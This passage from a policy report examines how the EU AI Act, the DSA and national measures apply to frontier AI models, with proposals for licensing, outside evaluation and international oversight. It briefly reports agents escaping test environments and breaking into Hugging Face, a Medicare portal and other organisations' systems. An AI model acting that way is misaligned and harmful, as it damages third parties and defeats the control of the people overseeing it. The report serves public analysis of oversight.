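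Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, a professional body for technology workers, asked where the skilled people to do all this would come from. The government wants its existing AI Safety Institute to do the evaluations.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act already covers much of the oversight of frontier models. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the rules began to apply generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

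All developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and loss of human control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes its powers, which increase in severity:

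- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, with outside experts if it wishes, and obtain access to the model and its source code.
- Article 93 lets it require a developer to comply or reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

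For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 3% fine would be more than €9 billion. The EU can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing an evaluation, so it no longer has to wait for an invitation, as it did with Mythos.

#### How this differs from the DSA

| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the strictest duties cover | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users, once designated | The most advanced general-purpose models, however few people use them |
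| What the Commission can examine | The company's risk assessment, data and algorithms | The model itself |
| Taking a service or model off the market | A national authority asks a court, after several other steps | The Commission requires it directly |
| Highest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Use against chatbot developers by December 2026 | An open case over Grok on X | Requests for information |

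Under the DSA, the Commission examines how a service affects users and the public, which suits the images Grok posted on X. Under the AI Act, it can examine the model itself and look for a dangerous ability that has not yet hurt anyone. The two laws overlap when a chatbot is part of a designated service. The AI Office also enforces the AI Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain AI practices for systems built into such services, so Grok on X could face action under both laws.

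Under either law, the Commission can also close a case early by making a company's promised changes binding, as it did with TikTok Lite.

#### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right, because he represents developers in dealings with the office and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported the requests in August.

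The Commission then addressed accidents inside laboratories. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the EU could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

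Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October the office's scientific advisers held a special meeting about models that had escaped control. As of December 2026, the Commission is not known to have evaluated a model under Article 92, ordered a restriction or imposed a fine.

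The Commission may not have the power to deal with accidents that happen in a developer's internal tests. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers argue that this exempts such tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If they are right, an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal could fall outside the law simply because OpenAI had not released it. The Commission evidently disagrees, since its questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. It has a good practical argument, since a test that breaks into another company's computers is no longer only research, at least for that company. But no court has decided the question.

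Staffing is also a problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement powers took effect. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Even a larger team would depend heavily on what developers choose to measure. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that companies still largely decide what counts as "safe", which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they need not disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public classification of these choices so that the office could compare companies.

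### Are many small tools better than one good one?

The best argument for the scattered tools is that they are already available. A government that finds a chatbot undressing children in photographs can't wait two years for a new law. The tools can also work very quickly, as Indonesia's block on Grok showed.

But a government can act quickly only once it knows about a problem. The images of January 2026 were public, and journalists wrote about them every day. The Medicare breach left no visible trace, so Australia could not respond until OpenAI told it about the breach. For frontier models, problems that are hidden from the public may be the more dangerous kind.

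Another argument is that many countries can try different remedies and learn from one another. This has happened on a small scale, for example when Italy's competition authority reused its DeepSeek remedy with two other companies. Regulators elsewhere could learn much less from the Grok blocks because, without published tests, they could not tell whether the safeguards worked.

Critics say the tools come too late and respond only to what people can see, and the record largely supports this. The main exceptions are the Irish data protection authority's dealings with Meta and other companies before a launch, but even those concerned personal data rather than what a model can do.

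The tools are also easy to use for political ends. Turkey's order against Grok's posts protected its president from insults. The American case is harder to judge, because Anthropic had been in a bitter dispute with the Trump administration earlier in the year. There is no good evidence that the June letter was revenge. Mayer Brown thinks the fear of foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, and the government withdrew the controls within three weeks. Still, one official could shut off two widely used models without publishing evidence or consulting other agencies, and a less scrupulous government could use the same method to punish a company.

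The worry that firms will move to lenient countries has some support in data protection, where OpenAI escaped an Italian fine because it had opened an office in Ireland. The worry applies less to the AI Act, because the Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a developer gains nothing by choosing Dublin over Rome. A company could still withhold its newest models from Europe. That would protect Europeans from some misuse by people in Europe, but not from an agent that breaks into their computer systems from abroad.

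### Proposals to fill the gaps

The June letter was in effect a licensing system for two models, put together in an afternoon. A proper licensing system would require developers to get permission before release, under criteria known in advance. Mayer Brown suggests a modest version, in which the Commerce Department would publish the technical features that make a model subject to export controls. The threshold would be hard to set. Anthropic argues that every developer's safeguards have some weakness, and that almost no developer could release a model if one narrow bypass were enough to have it withdrawn.

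Anthropic nevertheless supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a law sets out a fair and open procedure based on technical facts. The company has an interest in such a law, which would also protect it from another letter like Lutnick's. The conditions are still sensible, and an independent review of the evidence might have shown within days whether the June bypass was dangerous.

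In the US Senate, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. The bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the breach, and a single violation of that length would cost at most about $21 million. That is a small sum for a leading developer, so the information the board could gather would matter more than its penalties.

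Outside evaluation, which Australia proposes and the EU can already demand, would address the lack of testing. It would work best if it also covered models that companies use only internally. Hungary wants to place EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Martino Lena accepts that access is necessary but doubts it is enough while companies still set its terms. Inspectors inside a laboratory could at least see which tests it skipped. They would need the consent of the developers or the American government, and neither seems likely to give it readily.

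The gap is widest in coordination. Finland and Norway are leading an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen supports the initiative, but that the US government opposes international regulation for fear of harming innovation, and that President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". Without the United States, such a body could still share test results and warn its members about incidents, but it could make an American company report a breach or delay a release only if its members were prepared to close their markets together.
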